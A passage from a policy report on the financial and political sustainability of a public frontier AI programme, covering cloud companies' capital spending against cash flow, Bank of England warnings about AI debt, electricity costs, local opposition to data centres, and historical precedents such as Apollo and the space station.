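A government could leave most of the spending to private companies and pay only for the research it wants, but this depends on private finance lasting. The largest cloud companies are close to spending more on capital than their operations generate in cash. Their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. Epoch AI calculates that, on those trends, capital spending had already overtaken operating cash flow at Oracle by mid-2026 and was overtaking it at Amazon, and would do so at Alphabet and Meta in 2027 and at Microsoft in 2028.

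Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026), even though its operating cash flow grew by 30%. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that all five companies remain profitable. But they now depend more on investors, who can change their minds faster than customers under long contracts.

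Observers disagree about how close the limit is. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, describes capital as the main bottleneck in building data centres. Such companies have to raise money project by project, so they may reach the limit sooner than Amazon or Google. Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders were willing to back Anthropic before its revenue surged. It published that judgement in August, before the sharp market swings of November.

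On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI finance had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for financial trouble to spread. It estimates that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and that their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Many of those commitments, such as leases and guarantees, are not on the companies' balance sheets.

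The AI boom may also be making government AI programmes more expensive, because a state that borrowed to buy chips would compete for capital with the companies it wanted to match. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. Government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several rich countries, although the Bank attributes the recent rise in Britain mostly to energy prices and economic growth.

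In a crash, tax revenue would fall, guarantees might come due, and a private laboratory with a government contract might fail. But the leading companies would also slow down, chips and data centres would become cheaper, and experienced researchers would be easier to hire. A government that had kept some borrowing capacity in reserve could then catch up for less money, though one that had already borrowed heavily for older chips probably could not.

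### Keeping voters on side

Voters notice their electricity bills long before they see any benefit from AI research. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC, power plants are paid to promise that they will be available, and households bear part of that cost whether or not they use AI. The price of these promises rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and the market's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase.

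Local opposition can stop a project even when the national government supports it. Between May 2024 and March 2025, opponents blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research group. Residents mostly object to noise, water use, power lines and higher bills. A finished data centre also employs few people, so it offers a town less than a car factory of the same cost would.

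Leicht's plan includes $80 billion of political compensation, which he calls "a package of bribes", to address this kind of opposition. Some of it would go to people who lose out because of AI. He also expects a public laboratory to be more popular than a commercial one because it would not need to sell addictive products or compete for children's attention. That advantage would weaken if the laboratory had to earn most of its income from customers.

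Payments can buy consent for a site, but a long programme also has to survive changes of government. NASA's share of federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 1.2% in 1974. The decline began before the first Moon landing, partly because NASA had finished building its main facilities and partly because the Vietnam War and new social programmes needed money. A fire that killed three astronauts in 1967 also damaged confidence. Apollo still reached the Moon because it had a clear goal, a deadline and hardware that the government had largely paid for. After it succeeded, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

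Two votes in 1993 suggest that spreading the work across many states and foreign partners can save a programme without such a goal. The space station and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, had both gone far over budget. The station, which had contractors in many states and several foreign partners, with Russia about to join, survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. Congress cancelled the accelerator after spending about $2 billion on it. The accelerator's benefits were concentrated in one state, and few other countries had contributed much.

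A government could protect a frontier programme in some of the ways that protected the station. Partners abroad would make it harder to cancel, and sites in several regions would give more politicians a reason to defend it. Both would raise costs and slow decisions, as has often happened in European joint projects. Support would probably be strongest if there were a visible rival, as there was for Cold War defence, or if ministries used the models every day and would notice if they stopped improving.
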